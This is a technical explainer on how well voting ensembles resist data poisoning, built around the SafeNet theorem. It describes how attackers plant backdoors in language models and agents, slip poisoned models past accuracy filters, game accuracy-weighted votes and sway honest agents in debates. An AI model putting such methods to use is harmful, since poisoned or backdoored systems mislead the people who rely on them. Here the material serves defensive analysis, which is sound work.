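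The theorem is too cautious, but at least one of its premises also fails on these photos, most likely independence. If ten clean models each erred independently on at most 28.32% of photos, the correct class would win more than half the votes on at least 87.7% of them. The ensemble was right on only 83.26%, even though it needed just a plurality. The guarantee still holds because the inequality is so loose, but an exact calculation from the same premises has no slack to make up for the failed premise.

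### The backdoor on handwritten digits

In the backdoor attack on 1s and 7s, one poisoned owner was enough to plant the backdoor in the jointly trained model, but the attack never succeeded against the ensemble, even with nine of the 20 owners poisoned.

With nine votes for 7, the correct answer gets a majority only if all 11 clean models read the image correctly. Suppose each misreads 1% of images. SafeNet's form then guarantees 51% accuracy and the exact tail guarantees 89.5%. Even 89.5% accuracy would mean about ten failures in 100 images, but the researchers saw none.

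A likely reason is that p is an average over images that vary in difficulty. Most handwritten 1s are easy for every model, while a few are hard for most of them. The attack worked better on images the models were already unsure about. A test on 100 easy images can therefore give better results than the guarantee for a typical image, but it doesn't show that the guarantee is too cautious for hard images.

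The assumption that poisoned members are always wrong also loosens the bound, but only on some inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues had the poisoned owners train on clean samples too, because a model trained on poisoned data alone would fail the accuracy filter. A model trained on both is often right. If the four poisoned members in the ensemble of 20 behaved like clean members on ordinary inputs, the vote would fail on about 0.0007% of those inputs, rather than 0.33%. When an input contains the trigger, the poisoned members do vote together for the wrong class, so an operator who cares about attacked inputs should not count on this slack.

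### Ties

The exact failure rate of 0.33% counts ties as failures, and ties make up 85% of it. A tie occurs when six clean members and all four poisoned members vote wrong, which splits the ensemble of 20 evenly. If the ensemble settled ties with a fair coin, it would be wrong on 0.19% of inputs.

Even-sized groups always need a tie-breaking rule, as Arrhenius and Markström (2024) point out in *More, better or different?*. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that when equally accurate, independent voters choose between two options and ties are broken fairly, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. Adding a 20th voter to a group of 19 therefore doesn't change the group's accuracy.

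When ties count as failures, adding a member can raise the failure probability. With 19 members, four of them poisoned, the exact failure probability is 0.22%. Adding a clean member that is 90% accurate raises it to 0.33%, because the vote can now tie. Adding a second such member lowers it to 0.08%. Owners who can choose the ensemble's size should therefore choose an odd number.

For an even ensemble under attack, it is still sensible to count ties as failures. Many programs settle a tie by choosing the class listed first. An attacker who knows this can target a class that wins ties, which makes every tie a failure.

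### Plurality with many classes

SafeNet outputs the class with the most votes, but its theorem requires the correct class to get more than half of them. This makes the bound looser when there are many classes, because clean members may spread their errors over several wrong classes, and the correct class can then win without a majority.

Suppose an attacker controls 40% of a large ensemble and casts all those votes for one wrong class. The clean members err with probability p and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. On average, the correct class receives 0.6(1 − p) of the votes. The attacker's class receives 0.4 from the poisoned members and 0.6p/9 from clean members that happen to make the same mistake. The correct class leads if

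0.6(1 − p) > 0.4 + 0.6p/9,

which simplifies to p < 0.30. Under the majority condition, p had to be below 0.167.

The same steps work for any number of classes, c, and any poisoned share, τ. The correct class leads on average if

p < ((1 − 2τ)/(1 − τ)) × ((c − 1)/c).

With two classes, this is SafeNet's tolerance condition. With ten, the permitted error rate p is 1.8 times as high, and it can never be more than twice as high. However many classes there are, the condition can hold only if fewer than half the members are poisoned, because at half, p would have to be below zero.

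Suppose an ensemble has 20 members, eight of them poisoned, and the 12 clean members are each wrong on 20% of inputs. The correct class then fails to get a majority on 72.5% of inputs. If the clean members' errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it fails to win a plurality on only 28%.

Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, also suggest that the bound is loose. Each of the ten owners' models classified about 54% of the photos correctly. With one owner poisoned, SafeNet's condition requires an error rate below 44.4%, but these models have an error rate of 46%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of 51.9% when the ensemble has to tolerate one poisoned owner. If the errors were independent, the exact majority calculation would give about 34%.

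An exact guarantee for plurality is harder to derive because the vote counts for different classes depend on one another. If the correct class has 15 of 20 votes, no other class can have more than five. *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019) attributes an error in an earlier formula by Mu and colleagues to treating the votes for the correct class and the votes for its strongest rival as independent.

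In *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023) replace the linked vote counts with independent ones that have the same averages. This at most doubles the calculated probability of error. For independent voters with identical voting probabilities, they show that the error of a plurality vote falls exponentially with the number of voters when each voter is more likely to choose the correct class than any particular wrong one. With ten classes, a voter who is right only 20% of the time can meet this condition.

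Scattered votes leave the winner with a narrow lead. If the leading class has eight votes, the runner-up has six, and six go to other classes, one changed vote can produce a tie. *Run-Off Election* (2023) proposes a second round in which every model chooses between the top two classes. If five of the six scattered votes then go to the leader, it wins 13 to 7, and two changed votes in that round would not overturn the result. An attacker could also change which classes reach the second round, so a certificate for this method must cover both rounds.

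These results depend on clean members making different mistakes. If half of their errors fall on the attacker's class, the limit on p at 40% poisoned drops from 0.30 to 0.22. If all of them do, the limit returns to 0.167, and the failure rate in the ensemble of 20 returns to 72.5%. Each such error removes a vote from the correct class and adds one to the attacker's class, as in a vote between two classes.

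An attacker can make the clean members' errors more likely to match the poisoned votes by choosing the target class well. Clean models that misclassify a 7 are more likely to label it 1 than 8, so an attacker who wants 7s misclassified should target 1. In their targeted attacks, Chaudhari and colleagues gave each chosen image the label that a separate model ranked second, because clean models are most likely to confuse the image with that class. A guarantee that relied on scattered errors would therefore need evidence about which wrong answers the clean members share, as well as how often they err. SafeNet's majority condition doesn't need evidence about shared wrong answers, because it already counts every clean error as a vote for the attacker.

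## What justifies a limit on the number of poisoned members

Every calculation so far has taken t as given. Anyone who relies on the SafeNet theorem needs a reason to believe that an attacker could not have poisoned more than t members. Underestimating t even slightly can raise the failure rate sharply. In the ensemble of 20 with p = 0.1, the exact worst-case failure rate is 0.33% with four poisoned members, 4.4% with six and 34% with eight.

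### Separate owners and separate data

In SafeNet, the limit is justified because each data owner trains its model separately, so a poisoned owner casts only one vote, even if it mislabels every record or submits a model that the attacker built. Chaudhari and colleagues report that SafeNet can in some cases tolerate poison in around 30% of the training data.

Pooling data weakens this protection. Cao and colleagues proposed an ensemble in which each member trains on the data of a small group of owners. With 20 owners, four of them poisoned, there are 190 possible pairs, and 70 of them (37%) include a poisoned owner. With groups of four, 62% of the possible groups include one, so most members are poisoned. Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with this pooled design on handwriting from 100 people, using groups of two and four for the latter, and could certify more correct answers with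 SafeNet at high poisoning rates.

When one company holds all the training data, it can split the data among the members itself. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of members. An image with remainder 7 goes to member 7, and no other member trains on it. Adding one bad image therefore affects one member, and adding four affects at most four.

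The rule that assigns each example to a member must depend on that example alone. If the company assigned examples in list order, inserting one at the top would move every later example to a different member, so a single change would affect every member. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one member's data and may add the new version to another's.

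Levine and Feizi also consider an attacker who can change only labels. In that case they compute the hash from the image alone, so a flipped label affects only one member. Every member can also learn from all the images without their labels, because members can safely share anything the attacker can't change.

When a company splits its own data, t depends on the number of bad examples, whereas in SafeNet it is the number of bad owners. An attacker who knows the hash rule and can add 20 examples can place one in each of 20 parts. To withstand a given number of bad examples, the company needs more than twice as many parts, which leaves less data for each member. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. If a learner needs 1,000 clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of 100,000 could tolerate only a number of bad examples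 proportional to 100, the number of 1,000-example parts the company could fill. The paper concludes that, if the conjecture is true, disjoint splitting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Overlapping training sets

Many ensembles use random training sets instead. In bagging, each member trains on examples drawn with replacement from the whole dataset, so one example can appear in several training sets. If each member makes N draws from a dataset of N examples, the probability that it never draws a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so about 63% of the members train on that example. One bad example can then poison a majority of the members, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

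Drawing fewer training examples for each member reduces the expected number of poisoned members. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) trained 1,000 members, each on 100 images drawn from the MNIST digits. If 100 of the 60,000 training images are bad, a member avoids them all with probability (1 − 100/60,000)^100, or 84.6%, so about 154 of the 1,000 members would train on at least one.

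The overlap between members' training data can also be planned. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train a fixed number of members. If that number is two, every member has twice as much data as under disjoint splitting, but a bad example reaches two members. Poisoning two parts can affect fewer than four members, because the parts may share a member. For example, if part 1 is used to train members 1 and 2, and part 2 to train members 2 and 3, poisoning both parts affects only three members.

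The table shows how many of 20 members an attacker reaches by adding bad examples to a large dataset.

| Training sets | One bad example | Four bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint parts | at most 1 | at most 4 |
| Planned overlap, each part feeding two members | at most 2 | at most 8 |
| Random draws, each a twentieth of the dataset's size | 1.0 on average | 3.6 on average |
| Random draws, each as large as the dataset | 12.6 on average | 19.6 on average |

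The average number of poisoned members does not limit how many can be poisoned in a particular case. If each member trains on a random twentieth of the data, four bad examples reach more than four members 29% of the time. Bagging therefore offers only probabilistic bounds, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

All these counts treat a member as poisoned once it has trained on a single bad example, which is pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test of an ensemble of 20 language models, each trained on its own part of a dataset of human preferences. The attack altered a tenth of the dataset, enough to reach every member, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Yet when the target was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model trained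 on all the data and only 1.6% against the ensemble. An operator can't rely on that difference, because another attack might need fewer examples.

The limit also covers only attacks on training. A pattern added to an input might fool clean members that never trained on it. Those mistakes count towards p, so an estimate of p from ordinary inputs can be too low for inputs an attacker has altered.

### One attacker behind many members

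Suppose six of the 20 hospitals send their scans to the same contractor for labeling. An attacker who corrupts the contractor can poison the data of all six, and an ensemble planned for t = 4 may fail on 4.4% of inputs instead of 0.33%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions outside contractors as a possible way to reach developers' data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Before setting t, the owners should therefore list the suppliers, software and staff they share, and count how many members each could compromise. If anyone can join under any name, one attacker can register as many owners as needed, so no limit is justified without identity checks.

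A shared starting model is a more tempting risk because it saves so much time. Running every owner's model on every input under cryptographic protection is slow. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore offer a version of SafeNet in which all owners start from the same pretrained model and retrain only its last few layers, so the servers run the shared layers once per input. On clothing photos, standard SafeNet took about eight times as long as a single model, and this version took 1.62 times as long. The same guarantees hold only if nobody has tampered with the shared model. If someone has, every member may carry the same backdoor, so that t = m, however carefully the owners guard their own data.

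Retraining sometimes removes such a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one kind, triggered by headlines about future events, that fine-tuning on clean examples removed completely. Other backdoors survived fine-tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models on web text in which 0.1% of the data was poisoned, then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor's trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was present, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests,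 so an accuracy filter like SafeNet's would probably have let them through.

Members trained from scratch don't share a base model, but they can still share poisoned training text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. More clean text did not dilute the attack, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

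An ensemble of models from different developers can therefore have t = m, even if the models differ greatly in size, because the same few hundred web pages may be in all their training data. However, Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

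Splitting the text by hash would force the attacker to add more documents. If each of 20 members trained on its own twentieth of the text, 250 documents spread at random would give each member 12 or 13 on average, far fewer than the 100 that failed. An attacker who knew the hash rule and had 1,000 documents could aim 250 at each of four members, or reach nine members if slightly more than 100 each were enough. But this estimate of t comes from experiments with a few backdoors, whereas Levine and Feizi's limit of one member per added example holds for any poisoning attack.

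### Members that talk before they vote

Each model in SafeNet receives only the input, so a poisoned member cannot change another member's vote. Language-model agents, however, often read one another's answers and arguments and revise their own answers before voting, so every message from a poisoned agent becomes part of the clean agents' input. An error rate measured on agents working alone then no longer applies, and the attacker may end up with more than t votes.

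Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how often honest agents abandon correct answers during a debate. Three agents answered hard maths questions, then revised their answers over several rounds after reading one another's responses. In some groups, one agent was told to argue for a plausible wrong answer. The researchers took the questions that all the honest agents got right at first and counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer. For agents running Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of the questions without an adversary and on 30.8% with one.

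Without a debate, a majority vote would get all of these questions right, because two honest agents outvote one attacker. After the debate, losing one honest vote is enough to lose the majority. Assuming the attacker still voted wrong, the debate made the vote fail on 30.8% of these questions.

The damage varies with the group. With gpt-4.1 agents on the same questions, an adversary raised the figure only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest model from another family cut the figure from 30.8% to 6.1%. Speaking order also matters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last.

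Some results are more reassuring. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents starting in a correct majority on logic problems ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* finds that language-model agents are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents are. But these results describe average behaviour, and a guarantee has to hold against the most persuasive messages an attacker can write.

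Discussion is risky even without an attacker. Agents can all follow the rules and still endorse the same wrong answer, which *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) defines separately from attacks. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds that debate makes unanimous errors more common.

Some systems use discussion to reach a common decision, without a separate count of votes. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way *Byzantine*. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent announced a number and a justification to all the others, then voted to stop or continue. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

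With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning possible Byzantine agents in the instructions lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. In further runs, one to four Byzantine agents joined eight honest agents running the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of Byzantine agents. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. A silent vote can't stall in this way if late votes count as wrong. The task also had no correct answer, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy.

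### Filtering the messages

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and added a filter from older research on distributed computing. If up to B agents may be Byzantine, each honest agent ignores the B highest and B lowest numbers before making its next proposal. In one setting with two Byzantine agents, the filter raised the rate of agreement from 10% to 100% over ten runs. The filter also worked when B was set too high. With B set to six, the honest agents agreed in every run, whether the true number of Byzantine agents was zero, two or four.

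The Byzantine agents in this experiment had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range might evade the filter. The method also does not carry over directly to classifiers, because classes such as "T-shirt" and "trousers" have no highest or lowest value.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a filter for written answers. Each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, discards up to a set number of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They compared this with the method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, which relies on the confidence each sender reports. An attacker can defeat that method by always reporting full confidence.

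One test used problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers. The honest agents solved every problem before discussion. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right on 10% of problems under the confidence method and 93.3% with the new filter. The filter prevented most of the damage, but a vote before discussion would have been right on every problem, by four votes to three. Discussion is more useful when honest agents make mistakes that others can correct. On MATH-500, another set of maths problems, filtered discussion raised the accuracy of the weaker honest agents from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

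*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes another design, in which worker agents answer without contacting one another and separate evaluators score the answers. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that a dishonest minority cannot move very far. It needs an honest majority among the workers and another among the evaluators, who still have to read text that an attacker may have written. An operator can preserve the original premise by recording every agent's vote before discussion starts and counting only those votes.

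### When t is uncertain

Often nobody can give a firm limit, but the owners can estimate how likely various numbers of poisoned members are. Let T be the unknown number of poisoned members, and choose any value of t. Either T is greater than t, or it isn't and the earlier bound applies. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(T > t) + the failure bound at t.

The inequality holds for every t, so the owners can try several values and keep the one that gives the smallest total. Suppose p = 0.1 and an attacker has poisoned each of 20 members independently with probability q = 0.1. With t = 5, the chance that more than five members are poisoned is 1.1%, and the exact failure rate with five poisoned members is 1.3%, so the vote fails with probability at most 2.4%. With t = 4 or t = 6, the total is about 4.65%.

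If the clean members' errors are independent too, a direct calculation gives a much better result. In the worst case, every poisoned member votes wrong. A member then votes wrong with probability q + (1 − q)p, which is the probability that it is poisoned plus the probability that it is clean and makes a mistake. In the example, this is 0.19. The number of wrong votes follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that at least ten of the 20 votes are wrong is 0.17%.

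Ensembles become more reliable as they grow only if q + (1 − q)p is below 1/2. Equivalently, (1 − q)(1 − p) must be above 1/2, which is the tolerance condition with the probability of poisoning in place of the poisoned share. If p = 0.1, q must be below 0.444.

If the training sets are random, the owners can calculate q instead of guessing it. In the MNIST example, 100 bad images among 60,000 give q = 0.154. Each member draws its images independently, so the bad images also reach the members independently, as long as the attacker can't predict the draws. The clean members' error rate must then be below 0.409.

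Independence is much harder to defend when members share a supplier or base model. Suppose all 20 members use one base model, and there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in it that survives retraining. The average number of poisoned members is still two, but the vote now fails on an input containing the trigger with probability 10%, rather than 0.17%. Adding members that use the same base model does not reduce this probability.

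A common cause like this needs its own term in the sum. If the chance of a tampered base model is 1% and the members are otherwise poisoned independently as before, the failure probability is at most 1% + 2.4% = 3.4%. No ensemble built on that model can have a guarantee above 99%, however many members it has.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists the related open question of how to generalise the classical limit of fewer than one third Byzantine participants to AI systems that make errors and that attackers can influence. When members vote without communicating and are poisoned independently, the condition on q and p gives one answer. If members communicate, the probability of a wrong vote must also include the chance that an attacker persuades a clean member, which may depend on how many attackers take part and when they speak.

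## The error rate of the clean members

The SafeNet theorem also assumes that every clean member errs with probability at most p, and the guarantee is very sensitive to p. In the ensemble of 20 with four poisoned members, raising p from 10% to 20% increases the exact worst-case failure rate from 0.33% to 8.2%.

Owners can measure error rates on test data. But the guarantee depends on the error rate on the inputs the ensemble will receive in use, and an attacker may choose or alter some of those.

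### The accuracy filter

SafeNet's filter scores models on test data drawn equally from all the owners and drops those that score below a threshold φ. Poisoned owners may mislabel all the data they contribute. If they do, a clean model loses a point when it correctly identifies a 7 labeled "1".

Suppose eight of 20 owners are poisoned and clean models are right 80% of the time. In the worst case, a clean model scores 0% on the mislabeled 40% of the test data and 80% on the rest, or 48% overall. A threshold of 50% would drop most clean models. In general, the threshold φ must be below (1 − t/m)(1 − p), the clean share of the ensemble times the accuracy of the clean members.

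Lemma 5 of the SafeNet paper gives the amount of test data needed. If φ meets this condition, then all clean models pass the filter with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the pooled test set has at least

(2 + δ)m ln(1/ε)/(δ²(m − t)p)

samples, where δ = ((1 − φ)m − t)/((m − t)p) − 1. The proof uses the same Chernoff bound as the accuracy theorem, but it counts one model's errors over many samples instead of many models' errors on one input.

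Chaudhari and colleagues give an example with m = 20, t = 8, p = 0.2, φ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. Here δ = 6/2.4 − 1 = 1.5, and the formula requires about 60 samples, or three from each owner.

The proof bounds the chance that the filter drops one particular clean model, but the lemma is about all of them. With 12 clean models, the chance of dropping at least one could be up to 12 times as high. Replacing ε with ε/12 fixes the proof and raises the requirement from about 60 samples to about 92.

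Sixty samples are enough in practice, because the Chernoff bound is loose here too. Clean owners provide 36 of them. The filter drops a clean model only if that model gets at least 18 of those 36 wrong, which happens with a probability of about 0.006%. The chance that the filter drops any of the 12 clean models is therefore below 0.1%.

A more serious problem with the example is that the clean share times the clean accuracy is 48%, which is above the filter's 30% but below the 50% that the tolerance condition requires for the vote. With p = 0.2, that condition allows t below 7.5, so eight poisoned members are too many. The filter would keep every clean model, but the theorem would still guarantee nothing. Whenever φ is below 50%, the tolerance condition is stricter than the filter's, so owners should check it first.

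### What passes the filter

The accuracy theorem assumes that every poisoned model passes the filter, so catching one doesn't improve the guarantee. In practice, the filter is useful for removing plainly bad models, whether their owners are dishonest or just have poor data.

The filter can't detect a well-made backdoor, because the clean owners' test samples don't contain the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes such backdoors as dormant during normal testing.

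An attacker who controls enough owners can get even a useless model past the accuracy threshold. In the example with eight poisoned owners, the attacker supplies 40% of the test data and can label it to match the poisoned models' answers. Those models then score at least 40%, above the 30% threshold, even if they are wrong on every correctly labeled sample.

The filter also puts only a loose bound on p. Suppose four of 20 owners are poisoned and clean models are right 90% of the time. The filter keeps these clean models only if φ is below 72%. But a model can score 72% by matching all of the attacker's labels, which make up 20% of the data, and getting only 65% of the remaining samples right. A filter that keeps models with a 10% error rate can therefore also let through models with a 35% error rate.

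A test set that is large enough for the filter may be too small to estimate p accurately. If a model gets six of 60 correctly labeled samples wrong, its measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 19% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If every clean member got 19% of inputs wrong, the worst-case failure rate would be 6.6% instead of 0.33%.

### Inputs that an attacker selects

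Even a perfectly measured p is an average over many inputs, and a targeted attacker cares only about particular ones. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by using a separate model to find 100 images it classified with low confidence. One poisoned owner then trained on those images with wrong labels. The table shows how many of the 100 received the attacker's label.

| Data | Single model trained on all data | Ensemble |
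|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 94% | 21% |
| All ten digits | 90% | 10% |
| Clothing, networks with one hidden layer | 100% | 38% |
| Clothing, two hidden layers | 100% | 46% |
| Clothing, three hidden layers | 100% | 32% |

When the attacker picked high-confidence images instead, the attack succeeded against the ensemble on at most 1% of the images of clothing or of all ten digits.

The ensemble helped on low-confidence images, but far less than a calculation from average error rates would suggest. For the digits 1 and 7, if each of the 19 clean models misread 1% of images and their errors were independent, an ensemble with one poisoned vote would fail on less than one image in ten trillion. For the ensemble to fail on 21% of images, independent clean models would each have to misread about 36% of them.

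Some of these failures would happen without an attacker, because clean models often misclassify low-confidence inputs. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, models got over half of such inputs wrong before any poisoning, so the researchers left those inputs out of the attack. Someone relying on the ensemble still gets a wrong answer, whether or not an attacker caused it.

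In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much error rates vary between images. They trained 100 clean models on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 easiest and 50 hardest images in each class by subtly altering 1% of the training data. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the easy images and 93.83% on the hard ones.

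These attacks were on single models. The ensemble analysis already counts the poisoned votes as wrong, so the clean models' error rates are the more useful figures. Xu and colleagues show three images of cars, which clean models misclassified 0.12%, 32% and 97% of the time. If clean members made independent errors at those rates, a vote of 16 clean and four poisoned members would almost never fail on the first image, would fail 42% of the time on the second, and would almost always fail on the third. These rates are somewhat higher than they would be for finished models, because they include predictions from early in training.

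Owners can rank their own test images in the same way and calculate p separately for the hardest tenth. Xu and colleagues suggest giving these inputs extra protection, such as manual inspection or a check for disagreement within an ensemble. But the ranking is reliable only if the models are well trained. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, it did not consistently predict which images were easy to poison.

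### Owners with different data

Error rates also vary by class when owners hold different kinds of data. Suppose six of 16 clean owners have never collected a 7, so their models misread every 7 but nothing else. If a tenth of all inputs are 7s, each of these models has an error rate of 10%, which seemed to allow a guarantee of 99.67%. But their six errors plus four poisoned votes are enough to make the ensemble fail on every 7.

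Chaudhari and colleagues varied how unevenly the classes of clothing were spread across ten owners. Accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike, though the ensemble kept reasonable protection until the imbalance was extreme. In the most extreme case, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the pooled test data, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. The researchers advise against using SafeNet in that case, but they count it as an advantage that the owners learn of the problem during a training phase that takes little compute and can then switch to another method.

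The filter can worsen results for an owner with unusual data. A hospital that mostly treats a rare disease may have the best model for that disease but score poorly on other owners' scans. Dropping its model would remove the vote that patients with the disease most need.

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, studied ensembles whose members report a probability for each class instead of casting a vote. These reports can be combined with a trimmed mean, which discards the few highest and lowest values for each class and averages the rest. They prove that corrupted members can change the winning class only if its lead in the honest reports is small compared with the spread of those reports. With 17 members, four of them corrupted, the winner can't change if the lead is at least 5.6 times the standard deviation of the honest reports. Since a lead can't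 exceed 1, this guarantee requires a standard deviation below about 0.18. Members trained on very different data will often fail to meet the guarantee's conditions.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, show the same effect. With 17 members, four of them corrupted, the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 44.9% when the members' data were moderately unequal and 32.5% when the data were more unequal. A neural network trained to combine reports under attack did better, but its accuracy also fell, from 49.6% to 38.6%. Training this network requires data that the server can trust, which SafeNet's owners may not have.

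### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee holds for inputs with a backdoor trigger as long as the trigger doesn't change the clean members' error rates. The white pixel in Chaudhari and colleagues' backdoor attack probably doesn't change them, because the attack failed every time against the ensemble, which would have been unlikely if the pixel also misled clean models.

Other patterns can mislead models that nobody has poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 patterns that worked like backdoor triggers. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for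 90% of test reviews.

Tao and colleagues searched each model separately, so a patch that fools one member of an ensemble may not affect the others. But they trace these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data, which may be similar across members. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training photos show cows in fields. If every owner's photos show cows in fields, a grassy background could mislead the whole ensemble.

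An attacker could therefore look for a trigger that activates the backdoor in the poisoned members and also causes errors in the clean ones. Even a partial effect on the clean members would help the attacker. If the trigger raised their error rate from 10% to 30%, the ensemble of 20 with four poisoned members would fail on 34% of triggered inputs.

Owners can check a suspected trigger by adding it to test images and measuring p again. They can't do this for a trigger they haven't thought of, and scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 patterns. Tao and colleagues retrained the models, which removed the weaknesses they had studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

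The inputs can also change without any attacker. If the hospitals buy new scanners, models trained on the old images may make more mistakes, and a p measured last year no longer applies. If the error rate rose from 10% to 20%, the ensemble of 20 would still fail so rarely without an attack that its owners might not notice how much weaker its protection against four poisoned members had become. Owners should therefore monitor the error rates of individual members as well as the accuracy of the vote.

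### Votes weighted by accuracy

If the owners have measured each member's accuracy, they can give the better members more weight, which works when the voters are honest. Suppose three independent, honest voters choose between two options, and one is right 95% of the time while the other two are each right 70% of the time. A simple majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the group would do better to follow its best member.

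Berend and Kontorovich analyze the general rule, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If voters err independently, both options are equally likely to be correct, and each voter's error rate pᵢ is known, the best possible rule gives each vote the weight

ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

A voter who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, and one who is right 99% of the time gets 4.60. The voter who is 99% accurate can outvote two who are 90% accurate, or 11 who are 60% accurate.

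The rule assumes that a voter's past accuracy predicts its accuracy on the next input. An attacker can break this assumption by training a highly accurate model, adding a backdoor, letting the model gain a large weight on ordinary inputs, and then using that weight when the trigger appears. The table shows the result for 20 members, four of them poisoned, when the clean members are right 90% of the time.

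| Measured accuracy of poisoned members | Votes each is worth, if a clean member has one | Clean errors that cause a failure | Failure rate on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 6 | 0.33% |
| 99% | 2.1 | 4 | 6.8% |
| 99.9% | 3.1 | 2 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 4.2 | 0 | 100% |

Small test sets make this easier for the attacker. A member with no errors in 60 samples has a measured error rate of zero, so the formula gives it infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich also analyze a rule for small test sets that sets each weight to the measured accuracy minus one half. Under this rule, a poisoned member with a perfect record gets a weight of 0.5 and a clean member with 90% accuracy gets 0.4. A failure still requires six clean members to err, so the failure rate stays at 0.33%. They note that this rule can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert, but this limitation is useful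 when that expert may be poisoned.

The protection disappears if the clean members are weak. At 60% accuracy, each clean member gets a weight of only 0.1, so four poisoned members with perfect records have more than half of the total weight.

Weights can still be useful when nobody has tampered with the members. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) combines three models that read road signs. With many classes, all three may disagree, leaving no majority. The paper weights each model by how likely its mistakes are and how dangerous they would be. For instance, reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 is worse than confusing two warning signs. The paper reports better accuracy and safety than single models achieve on images altered to cause errors. However, the attacks it tests change only the images, and a poisoned model that behaved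 well in testing could earn the largest weight.

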